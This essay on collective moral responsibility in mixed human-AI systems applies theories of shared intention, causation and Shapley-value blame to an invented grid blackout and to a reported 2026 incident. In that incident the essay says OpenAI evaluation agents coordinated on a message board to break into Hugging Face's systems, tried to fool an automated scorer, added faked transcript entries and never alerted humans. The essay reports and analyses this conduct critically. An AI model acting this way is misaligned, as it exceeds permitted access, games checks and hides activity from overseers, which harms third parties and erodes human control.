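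Searle (1990), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, denies that we can analyse shared intentions into individual ones. He compares people in a park who all run to a shelter when it starts to rain with dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle thinks the difference lies in their minds. Each dancer has a special kind of intention, "we are running to the shelter", and her own intention to run derives from it. This "we-intention" still belongs to an individual, and she can have it even if she is wrong about everyone else. I might think "we are pushing the car" when the man beside me is only stretching his calves.

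Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller gave a simpler account in 1988. On their view, someone has a we-intention if she intends to do her part in the group's action, believes that the conditions for success obtain, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle objected with the example of business graduates who have all read Adam Smith. Each intends to help humanity by selfishly pursuing his own career, and believes the others will do the same. They seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they are not cooperating. Tuomela's later theory is closer to Gilbert's joint commitment and requires, among other things, that the participants share a reason for acting as a group. The house painters who agree only on the result might not meet that requirement.

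Bratman locates the "we" in what each person intends, while Searle locates it in the kind of intention each person has. We may not have to choose between them, since Butterfill (2025) suggests that we may need several kinds of theory to cover shared intention even among two or three people.

A group that fails some of Bratman's conditions might still share an intention in another way, because Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, though *Merging Minds*, by Lyreskog and colleagues, presents them as holding "if, and only if" people share an intention. Blomberg and Hindriks think the core of the account, roughly the first three conditions, is arguably necessary, so failing those is stronger evidence that a group doesn't share an intention.

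### The grid operators

The workshop paper's test requires people to intend the outcome together. None of the operators intended a blackout, so the first condition fails and the other conditions have nothing to apply to. The same is true of almost every accident, so it is more informative to ask whether the operators shared an intention to keep the grid running.

Each operator intended his own company's equipment to run safely. He may have expected the other companies to look after theirs, but on Bratman's view expecting this is different from intending it. Nothing in the case suggests that he was disposed to help them, or that he intended to succeed by way of their intentions. He also did not intend the companies' plans to fit together, and they did not, because the three companies could not all disconnect their agents at once without causing a blackout. The fourth condition probably fails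 too, since each operator would have carried on with his own work if the others had lost interest in theirs. The requirement that these intentions be out in the open also fails, because the operators did not have them.

The answer might be different on Tuomela and Miller's early account. If each operator believed that the grid would be stable as long as every company looked after its own equipment, and thought that the others believed this too, he might have intended to do his part in keeping it stable. He would then be like one of Searle's graduates, and Searle seems right that this is not cooperation. Even if it were, the operators would have shared an intention to keep the power on, and the test is whether they intended what actually happened.

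Bratman's conditions are not much help with an operator and his own three agents, because Bratman designed them for small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, "duets and quartets rather than orchestras with conductors". The operator is more like a conductor, since he gives his agents their instructions.

### Three reasons for failing the test

A mixed system can fail the test because its AI agents lack the right kind of intentions, because its people each intend only their own tasks, or because the failure is emergent and nobody intends it. Only the first reason is specific to AI.

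Whether AI agents have intentions depends on what an intention requires. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a definition that might apply to AI. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its act if it would have acted differently had the act made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. The definition assumes that the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, given its own beliefs and preferences. If a grid agent disconnected, but would have stayed connected had it learned that disconnecting would not protect the equipment, it intended to protect the equipment. A fuse would have blown whether or not this protected the equipment, so it intended nothing. The agent would still have disconnected if doing so had no effect on whether there was a blackout elsewhere, so it did not intend the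 blackout.

This is a thin kind of intention, and Bratman's conditions require much more, including intentions about other people's intentions. But if we apply this test only to moral agents, as we should with the first test, it doesn't matter that the AI agents lack intentions.

The operators intended only their own tasks but, as with the first test, this was because of how the companies had arranged the work. People can affect one another without a common task, as drivers in a traffic jam do, and AI agents probably make this easier.

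Even operators with a common task would not have intended the blackout, because none of them had thought that the nine agents might cause one. But someone can intend an emergent failure. A malicious operator who had seen all three companies' records could have sent the signal on purpose. He would have controlled only three agents and needed six, but on Bratman's view he could intend a blackout as long as he could predict that the others would react. Without someone like him, an emergent failure will normally be an accident.

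The same problem arises without AI. If nine technicians had been in charge of the equipment instead of nine AI agents, each with orders to disconnect on that signal, and they had never spoken to one another, the blackout would have been the same and nobody would have intended it. The encyclopedia has a similar case, in which people badly damage the environment as a side effect of their separate projects. Philosophers disputed whether this was something they did together long before anyone worried about AI agents. If a lack of intention rules out collective responsibility for the blackout, it also rules it out for the technicians and the polluters, so it cannot show that systems of people and AI raise a special problem.

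### Whose intention is it?

*Merging Minds* raises another worry, which may be more specific to the technology. A brain interface could give someone a new desire or intention whose origin is unclear. In a large network, several people might each control part of an action whose overall goal none of them understands, and someone might contribute without knowing that any action was taking place. For the most closely connected networks, Lyreskog and colleagues suspect that it makes no sense to ask who in the network decided something.

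However, where an intention came from is a separate question from whose it is. If a doctor accepts an AI system's suggestion to prescribe a drug, she intends to prescribe it, just as she would if a colleague had suggested it.

Intentions are harder to attribute when nobody accepts the result as their own. Suppose a hundred growers use swarm software to set the price of their apples, and it produces a price that none of them proposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most participants in the debate accept some version of the "Individual Ownership Thesis", roughly the view that intentions belong to individuals. On that view, perhaps nobody intended that price. But each grower intended to let the software set it, and that may be enough to make them answerable for the price, at least if they could see that the software might set a bad one.

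Nobody in the grid case intended a blackout. The decision to disconnect was meant to protect some equipment, whether it belonged to the agents, the operators who instructed them or the developers who trained them. The same is true if it belonged to a company, since companies may have intentions of their own. To apply this test, we therefore don't need to settle whose decision it was.

### Is a shared intention necessary?

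Some philosophers, including Steven Sverdlik in 1987, have thought that responsibility for a result is collective only when more than one person intends it. Blomberg and Hindriks answer with the case of the two bank robbers who never speak. Each robber knows that he is helping to bring about both robberies, and this knowledge connects him to the whole outcome much as a shared intention would.

Blomberg and Hindriks also try to explain why partners who share an intention would normally be more to blame. They reject one possible explanation, that partners are more likely to succeed. If a teller panics and is slow to hand over the money, a partner would stay and keep the customers back, whereas a robber who cares only about the customers' phones might leave. But if a sniper and a clumsy marksman both want to kill someone and both do, the marksman is just as much to blame, even though he was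 more likely to miss.

They think the real difference is in what the robbers want and intend. Partners each intend the robbery, and each also intends that the other's intention succeed, so each is complicit in the other's wrongdoing as well as his own. They compare someone who blurts out an acquaintance's secret with someone who planned when, how and to whom to reveal it. The planner is usually worse, though not always, since people sometimes plan one wrong to avoid a greater one. This seems the better explanation, and it also suggests that the intention test looked plausible because the clearest examples of people who are to blame together are people who plotted together.

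Blomberg and Hindriks also deny that acting with others reduces a person's blame. They imagine someone who intentionally brings about a bad outcome with other people, then replace those people with advanced robots while keeping his intention and contribution the same. There seems to be no reason to blame him any more or less.

Lyreskog and colleagues object that it is far from clear whether the version with robots involves any collective responsibility, or whether it could if the robots became agents by interacting with people. They add that Blomberg and Hindriks assume that individual responsibility fully explains collective responsibility. The first objection is fair, since replacing the other people with robots may leave only one responsible agent. But it doesn't damage the argument, which is about how much blame that agent deserves. The second objection matters more, because someone who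 thinks a group can deserve blame beyond what its members deserve will say that the example leaves something out. Even so, it gives no reason to think that the man is less to blame.

If that is right, people can't reduce their blame just by pointing out that AI agents did most of the work. But the man in the example intends the harm, and the operators did not. Replacing people with machines also tends to change what one can reasonably expect. A pharmacist can usually rely on an experienced colleague to question an absurd dose, but it might be careless to rely on a new program to do so.

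### Intending to do one's part

Christopher Kutz requires less than Bratman does, since he holds that people who act together need only intend to do their own parts, not the whole. This suits large organisations, where a clerk may process forms all day without caring what they are for. According to Blomberg and Hindriks, Kutz even allows that some or perhaps all of the people acting jointly may not intend to contribute to what they do together, as long as they know their actions are likely to contribute.

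The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem about what counts as a "part". If my part in our walk is just to walk at a certain pace, I can intend to do my part and also intend to trip you. If my part is to do my share of *walking together*, then we have used the idea we were trying to explain. This is a serious problem for a theory of acting together, but it seems less serious for a theory of blame, because we can ask whether someone knew what he was contributing to.

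The operators fail even this weak test. Each may have intended to do his part in supplying electricity, but none knew that his agents were likely to contribute to a blackout.

### Harm that nobody intends

We often blame people for accidents. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend, aware that a car may be coming, is reckless because he knowingly takes a serious risk without a good enough reason. A driver who doesn't notice the bend because he is choosing a song is negligent because he is unaware of a risk he should have noticed. Neither intends to hurt anyone. We would still blame both, though normally less than someone who drove at a pedestrian on purpose.

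Sverdlik later made an exception to his claim for a case of group negligence, in which a team of surgeons leaves a sponge in a patient. Blomberg and Hindriks reply that the surgeons are plausibly still performing the operation together intentionally. So the example shows that people can be collectively responsible for a harm they did not intend, but not that they can be responsible without intending anything together.

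Imagine two neighbours, not on speaking terms, burning leaves beside the same dry hedge. Each can see the other's fire and knows that the two fires together might set the hedge alight. The hedge catches, and a house burns down. The neighbours had no common project, and neither wanted the hedge or the house to burn, but both seem clearly to blame.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness in a way that fits such cases, because intention does not enter into it. They compare what someone did, $a$, with an alternative, $a'$. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which, according to his beliefs beforehand, $a$ made the outcome more likely than $a'$ would have. If it made it no more likely, $\delta$ is zero. Let $c$ be the cost of an action, and let $N$ be a number greater than any of the costs. A larger $N$ means that we give less weight to cost as an excuse. The degree of blameworthiness relative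 to that alternative is

$$\delta \times \frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

and the overall degree is the highest figure for any alternative.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a blackout this winter if he does nothing, and a 5 per cent chance if he arranges a joint test with the other companies. Then $\delta$ is 0.25. If the test costs 2 units more than doing nothing and $N$ is 10, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. We should not take the number too seriously, since the choice of $N$ is partly subjective, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. But the formula captures what is wrong with recklessness, because it makes an operator more to blame the more he thinks he is raising the risk and the less it would cost him to avoid it.

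The formula handles negligence less well. An operator who has never thought of a blackout assigns it zero probability whatever he does, so $\delta$ is zero and he escapes blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by assuming that the agent's beliefs are reasonable. If his beliefs are unreasonable because his ignorance is culpable, we would have to use the probabilities he should have had.

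The intention test seems too strict if collective responsibility just means that several people are responsible for the same outcome. Operators who ignored a warning about a blackout could hardly defend themselves by saying that they had never agreed to cause one. A shared intention is still a good sign that people acted together, which matters for stricter notions of collective responsibility, and it normally makes them more blameworthy. Plotting a blackout, for example, is much worse than ignoring a warning about one.

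## The third test: contributing to the outcome

The third test requires all members of the group to contribute to the outcome. All nine AI agents disconnected their equipment and the power failed, so the grid seems likely to pass. But if contributing means making a difference, nobody contributed to the blackout, because no agent's disconnection made a difference by itself, and neither did the three disconnections by any one company's agents together.

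Lyreskog and colleagues do not define contributing, but they say that the more directly the parts of a system are connected, the harder it is to separate what each part intended and contributed, especially when the outcome is not simply the sum of the contributions. When four people fill a bath with buckets, we can measure what each poured in. The blackout is different because the first five disconnections have no effect on the lights, the sixth puts them out, and three more change nothing.

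David Cooper compared cases like this to a delicious stew (reported in Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019, *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*). The flavour depends on how the ingredients combine, so we cannot say how much of it came from the carrots, but we can say that the carrots contributed. The third test requires only that members contribute, so we do not need to measure how much each one did.

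### The but-for test

A but-for cause is an act without which the outcome would not have occurred. To apply this test to the grid, we take away one or more acts, leave everything else as it was, and count the disconnections that remain. Taking away one agent's disconnection leaves eight, and six are enough. Taking away one company's three leaves six, which is just enough. So no single agent or company is a but-for cause. Any two companies together are, because taking away their disconnections leaves only three.

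Elections can have the same structure. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern imagine a candidate who wins by eleven votes to none. No voter is a but-for cause of his victory, since he would still have won ten to one if she had voted against him. If he had won by six votes to five, each of his six supporters would have been a but-for cause. It would be strange to conclude that nobody's vote helped to elect him in the first case just because his margin was larger.

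The result is just as strange for the grid. If only two of the companies had set their agents to disconnect on the signal, there would have been exactly six disconnections, and each of the two would have been a but-for cause of the blackout. If the third company had also set its agents this way, the but-for test would have cleared the other two, although neither would have done anything differently.

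### The NESS test

A better test counts an act as a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS). An act passes if some set of things that actually happened, including the act, guarantees the outcome whatever else happens, but would not guarantee it without the act. Beckers (2023) credits the test to Wright in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. In one of Beckers's examples, two assassins shoot a man through the heart at exactly the same moment. Each shot was enough to kill him by itself, so neither assassin is a but-for cause of his death, but both pass the NESS test.

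To apply the test to an agent on the grid, we put it in a set with any five of the others. All six disconnected, and six disconnections guarantee a blackout whatever the remaining three agents do. Without our agent, the five disconnections left in the set don't guarantee a blackout, because the other four agents might have stayed connected. The same reasoning applies to each of the nine agents, so they all pass. A company also passes, because its three disconnections and another company's three are enough for a blackout, and the other company's three are not enough by themselves.

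The operators contributed by putting their agents to work, which led to the disconnections and then the blackout, though they disconnected nothing themselves. Beckers says that Wright meant his test to cover chains like this one, but that following chains can give absurd results. Suppose two assassins target the same man. If the first shoots, the man collapses and the second's bullet misses him, but if the first holds fire, the second's bullet kills him. We can then trace a chain from the first assassin's holding fire to the death, as if he had killed the man by not shooting him. Beckers avoids this by requiring that the act have some alternative that would not have led to the outcome by the same route, or by part of it. The operators meet this condition, because if one of them had not put his agents to work, there would have been no route from him to the blackout.

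All this assumes that all nine agents disconnected before the power failed. If it had failed after six disconnected but a moment before the other three did, those three would be like an assassin whose bullet arrives too late. If all three belonged to one company, that company would not have contributed to the blackout.

A system can fail the third test only if some member did nothing that helped to bring about the outcome. One of the monkeys with the shared virtual arm contributed nothing in some trials, and a company would have contributed nothing if its agents had all stayed connected. Even then, the other two companies could hardly deny responsibility on that ground, so we should leave only the third out of the group. In the grid case as described, the operators, the companies and the agents all contributed, so nobody needs to be left out. The system fails the test only if we read "contribute"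 as "be a but-for cause".

### Collins on diffuse collectives

Collins (2018), in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, deals with the same problem differently. Her example is the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a vast area of ocean full of small floating bits of plastic. Coca-Cola can say that if its bottles had not ended up there, Pepsi's would have. Everyone else who makes or uses plastic can say something similar, so it can seem that nobody caused the patch.

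Collins replies that the users of plastic caused it as a group, even though none of them did individually. She relies on an account of causation from List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, who were writing about whether mental states can cause behaviour. On their account, one thing makes a difference to another if two conditions hold:

1. In every relevantly similar situation where the first is present, the second is too.
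2. In every relevantly similar situation where the first is absent, the second is too.

They imagine a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes exactly 150 and recovers. The difference-maker was a dose of at least 150 milligrams. "Exactly 150" is too specific, because 200 would also have cured her, and "above 50" is too broad, because 100 would not have.

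By the same reasoning, the difference-maker for the blackout was that at least six agents disconnected within the same minute. "All nine agents disconnected" is too specific, because seven would have been enough, and "at least four agents disconnected" is not specific enough. The fact that one company's three agents disconnected fails both conditions. The lights would have stayed on if only those three had disconnected, and would still have gone out if only the other six had.

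On this account no company caused the blackout, whereas on the NESS test every company did. It is hard to say which use of "cause" is better, but the third test does not depend on the answer. If the cause was that at least six agents disconnected, then the agents that disconnected helped make that true, which seems enough for contributing. It is also not obvious that we need to say a group caused the blackout. Under List and Menzies's conditions, the cause is a fact about how many agents disconnected, and Collins goes further and attributes such a fact to a collective.

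Collins accepts that a diffuse collective can cause a harm, but she denies that it can be to blame for the harm or have a duty to repair it. Both require something like a decision or an intention, and a diffuse collective has no procedure for forming one. If most people who use plastic decided to clean up the ocean, that would be many individual decisions, not a decision by the group. She still thinks the causal claim is worth making, because people who have been harmed often want to know how it happened, even if the answer does not tell them whom to blame.

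So we could say that the agents on the grid caused the fatal blackout together, but it would not follow that the three companies and their agents, as a group, deserve any blame. Collins's argument leaves open whether an individual company could be to blame, because a company does have a procedure for making decisions.

### How close each act came to being decisive

Even if everyone contributed, they may not all have contributed equally. Chockler and Halpern measure how close an act came to being decisive. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on the act. The act's degree of responsibility for the outcome is then

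$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A but-for cause has a degree of 1, because nothing else needs to change. When the candidate wins by eleven votes to none, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter could decide the election, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

An agent on the grid is decisive only if exactly six agents disconnect, including that one. Nine did, so three others would have had to stay connected, which makes $k$ equal to 3 and the agent's degree 1/4. A company is decisive if one of the other two keeps its agents connected, because the outcome then depends on the six disconnections from both remaining companies. So $k$ is 1 and each company's degree is 1/2.

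The three companies' degrees add up to 1.5 and the nine agents' to 2.25, so the degrees are not shares of a whole. Their exact values are also somewhat arbitrary. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls the formula behind them "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that $1/2^k$ may sometimes be closer to our intuitions. That would reduce an agent's degree to 1/8 and leave a company's at 1/2.

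The measure seems to fit how people think about responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A model based on Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how people assigned responsibility to the players better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer. This is evidence about how people judge responsibility, but they could be wrong to judge it that way.

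### Dividing the outcome into shares

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, does produce shares that add up to the total. We imagine the members joining one at a time and record how much each adds when it joins. A member's share is the average of what it adds over every possible order of joining.

On the grid, let the total be 0 while there is no blackout and 1 once there is. The first five agents to join add nothing, the sixth adds 1, and the last three add nothing. Each agent comes sixth in 40,320 of the 362,880 possible orders, so its share is 1/9. If companies join instead of single agents, there are six possible orders. The first company brings three disconnections, the second brings three more and causes the blackout, and the third makes no difference. Each company comes second in two of the six orders, so its share is 1/3.

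A company's share is the same as the combined share of its three agents, but only because the companies are the same size. Suppose one company ran five of the nine agents and the other two ran two each. The large company's share would be 5/9 if we count by agents, but 2/3 if we count by companies. This is because the two small companies cannot cause a blackout without the large one, but either of them can cause one with it. The large company therefore makes a blackout possible when it joins second or third, but not when it joins first. Each small company's share is 1/6. So to say how much a company contributed, we first have to decide whether the contributors are companies or AI agents.

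### Blame for failing to coordinate

Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide blame instead of the outcome. They imagine a hundred fishermen by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish anyway, so he does too, and the fish die. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness, each man's blame is close to zero, because he correctly believed his own choice would make almost no difference. But if the fishermen could easily have agreed on a limit, they seem clearly to blame as a group.

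Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define blameworthiness for groups. They compare how likely the outcome was with how likely it would have been if the group had coordinated in some feasible way. They use Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, where $\delta$ is now the reduction in probability and the cost is the extra cost of coordinating. The group's overall degree of blameworthiness is again the highest figure, here across all the ways it could have coordinated. If the fishermen have no common language, coordinating may be so costly that the group is hardly to blame.

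To divide the blame, they calculate this figure for every subgroup and apply the Shapley value. They want each person's share to meet three conditions, and Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets them all. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Renaming people must not change anyone's share. And if someone adds at least as much to the blame of every subgroup in one situation as in another, their share must be at least as large in the first situation. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that Cooper would probably reject the first condition, since he thinks we cannot always divide a group's fault among its members.

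In the earlier example, one operator could cut the chance of a blackout from 30 to 5 per cent, which gave him a degree of blameworthiness of 0.2. Suppose instead that two companies must agree to keep their agents connected to get the same reduction at the same cost. Any two companies together, or all three, have a degree of 0.2. A single company has a degree of zero, because the other six agents could still cause the blackout. Whichever company joins second raises the figure from zero to 0.2, so each company's share is a third of 0.2, or about 0.067.

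I chose these probabilities; for a real grid somebody would have to estimate them.

They would need the probability of a blackout as things stood, its probability after each feasible attempt at coordination, and the cost of each attempt for every subgroup. Friedenberg and Halpern concede that a full model of how people might come to coordinate may be "prohibitively difficult, if not impossible". They simplify by attaching a cost directly to each set of probabilities that an attempt might bring about, but someone still has to estimate those costs and probabilities.

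Somebody also has to decide whose beliefs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern say it is not clear what a group's beliefs would be, so they allow either one member's beliefs or those that society considers reasonable. The choice can matter a great deal. In another of their examples, a committee of seven rejects a bill that needed four votes. One member who voted no thought each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and her degree of blameworthiness is about 0.073. Another who voted no put the chance at 40 per cent but otherwise had the same beliefs, and her degree is about 0.125. A third member voted for the bill but still has a degree of about 0.022, because she could have put more pressure on the others.

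This is a particular problem for emergent failures. None of the operators knew how the agents would behave together, so they may never have assigned any probability to a blackout, and blame based on their actual beliefs may come out as zero. We could instead use the beliefs they should have had, but we would first have to settle what they should have known, which we can't do with the Shapley value.

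### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

Causal shares can change when nobody's conduct does, so a company's causal share of 1/3 should not be read as a third of the blame. If only two companies' agents had disconnected, each of them would have had a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. When the third company's agents disconnect too, those figures fall to 1/2 and 1/3, although the first two companies have been as careless as before. And if one company's agents had disconnected a moment too late, it would have had a causal share of zero without having been any more careful than the others.

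Causal shares also leave out what people knew. If one company had asked the others to compare records and they had ignored it, its causal share would still be 1/3. Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame for this reason. They define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should expect to have, given what it believes before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that this is not a full account of moral blame, since it ignores people's intentions and what else they could have done.

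Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that methods based on causation and the Shapley value tend to put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task. A company that runs five agents is not necessarily more careless than one that runs two. They propose judging each party by what it should have known. Suppose an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. It decides one case wrongly, and the person would have made the same mistake. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold both the AI system and the designer of the handoff mechanism responsible, even though passing on this case would not have changed the result. If present AI systems are not moral agents, we should not hold the AI system responsible, but they may well be right about the designer.

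The opposite mistake is to think that someone who made no difference cannot be to blame. Beckers describes a firing squad member who knows that the victim will die whether or not he shoots. His shot does not make the death more likely, so he is not responsible under a definition based only on the probability of the outcome, and neither is anyone else in the squad. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Under his own definition, someone who causes a harm is also responsible if he believed he could have made himself less likely to cause it without making the harm itself more likely. Under this definition, a company would be responsible if it knew about the danger but left its agents as they were because the other two companies would black out the grid anyway. The companies in the grid case did not know, so whether any of them is to blame depends on whether it should have known.

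## The three tests applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

We invented the grid case, so it is simpler than a real case from July 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Several hundred of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although OpenAI had not asked them to.

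Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

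### What happened

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and meant to work in isolation. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a place where it could leave messages for other agents, and asked for help. Within a few hours more than fifty agents were writing there. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

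Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for another way to pass. They had worked out the answers using a forbidden method, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Some thought Hugging Face might hold clues to how the scorer worked, and on 11 July hundreds of them started trying to break in. About 700 took part. Early the next day many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside shut them down, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest.

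As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the agents were trying to fool a check that did not exist, and they could have passed just by handing in the answers they already had.

### What the agents knew about one another

The agents come much closer to satisfying the first test than the grid operators do. In the reasoning they produced before acting, many of them wrote excitedly about discovering the others. They called one another "peers" and the group a "collective", so they seem to meet even the requirement that members identify with the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the rest.

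One episode closely resembles Gilbert's example of Marta and José walking to the bank. An agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it, "please honor commit". The first agent apparently went ahead, after writing that "continuity and fairness says go". Gilbert takes such rebukes as a sign of joint commitment. But if Keshet is right about sampling, the agent could write both the promise and the remark about fairness without binding itself to anything. The agents may also have talked like a team because of their training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

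We can observe that the agents wrote these things, but we are interpreting when we say they were aware of belonging to a group, and some of the evidence for that is second-hand. The investigators could not read millions of words, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that it exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The agents also added faked entries to about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the ones the investigators found were small tests. The agents do not seem to have tried to disguise their written reasoning, which is the part of the records that matters most for this test.

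### What the agents were trying to do

People who saw different evidence gave different accounts of the agents' aim. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators thought the attacker was looking for material, such as reference solutions, that would let it avoid solving its assigned task. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to understand the scorer.

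The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help peers. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60 per cent as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, since another agent's attempt might show how the scorer had marked it. The investigators' conclusion is probably right, but it is a judgement about motives.

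Either aim could be shared, and by Bratman's standards the case for a shared intention is surprisingly good. The agents divided up the work, announced plans so that others could veto them, and often waited when another agent asked them to. This did not always work. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing, and went ahead. But people who share an intention also coordinate badly at times.

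There is also some evidence of intention in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's thinner sense, because at least one agent's behaviour seems to have depended on whether the attack would serve its purpose. This agent, one of the main coordinators, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test, and sent other agents to check. When they found no connection, the coordinator seems to have lost interest in the attack.

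The workshop paper's test requires members to intend the outcome, so we have to decide what the outcome was. The agents that joined intended to get into Hugging Face's systems, but there is little sign that they wanted to damage anything. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The break-in is the natural choice of outcome, because we don't excuse a burglar who only wanted to look at the papers in the safe. If we choose it, the agents seem to pass the test.

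The attack was therefore unlike the blackout, which nobody intended. But Wijk and colleagues think the agents did things together that even a very long-running agent could not have done alone, so the attack was still at least partly an emergent failure.

### The 500 agents that did not join

If the group is everyone who used the message board, it fails the third test, because about 500 of the 1,200 agents took no part in the attack. It makes more sense to leave those 500 out of the group than to clear the other 700 of responsibility, as with an electricity company whose agents had all stayed connected.

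Most of the 500 probably never faced the choice, because they were not active on the board while the attack was growing. Of the 533 agents that were active then, over 90 per cent joined in, so at most about fifty stayed out. Wijk and colleagues report only one agent that refused outright because it judged the activity malicious.

Some agents outside the attack may have helped it indirectly, for example by building tools that the attackers later used. Some of the 700 probably made no difference, because a few agents made the important discoveries and hundreds followed. Even the discoverers may not have been but-for causes, because so many agents were trying similar things that another might have succeeded a little later.

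The agent that refused did not warn anyone, although a reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked for its name so that people could honour it. The investigation found only between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. In Schmid's subway example, the agent that refused is more like a passenger who gets off at the next stop than the one who calls the police.

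### Passing the tests without being to blame

The agents that attacked Hugging Face come close to passing all three tests, yet on the majority view they cannot deserve blame, because they are not moral agents. This supports applying the tests only to moral agents. Otherwise the agents, rather than the people who launched them, appear to be to blame. The case does not refute Lyreskog and colleagues, who say only that mixed systems *may* fail the tests, and who treat passing them as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility.

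The agents' moral language complicates the case. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." We would blame a person more for saying that, because it would show that he saw the objection and ignored it. Occasionally the agents heeded an objection. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent dropped it. Anyone who says that AI agents cannot respond to moral reasons has to explain exchanges like this one. Perhaps training made such refusals likely without giving the agents any understanding of why they matter, which would also help explain why ethical concerns so rarely changed what the agents did.

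### The people at OpenAI

The staff who ran the evaluation presumably knew they were working on it together, but they did not know they were part of an attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The people who launched the agents clearly contributed to the attack, since it would not have happened otherwise. But they fail the intention test as the workshop paper words it, because they intended an evaluation, not a break-in. Their blame depends on what they knew about the risk, just as the four friends' blame for the bonfire depends on how windy they knew it was.

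OpenAI had warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May. On 26 June some agents gained control of an internal system that agents were already using to communicate. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were leaving messages again.

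Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a sign suggests negligence, while ignoring one suggests recklessness, so to blame any particular person we would need to know who saw what before the restart.

Wijk and colleagues could not settle this. OpenAI set the dates they were to examine, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its own investigation. As a result, we know a great deal about what the agents wrote to one another on 11 July, but much less about what the staff said to one another on 7 July, which would be more useful for deciding blame.

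### Who has had to answer for the attack

Officials have mostly directed their demands at OpenAI. In August the Iowa Attorney General, one of a coalition of state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI, said the company had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another firm. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names the company's chief executive in its title, but the subpoena it announces requires answers from OpenAI.

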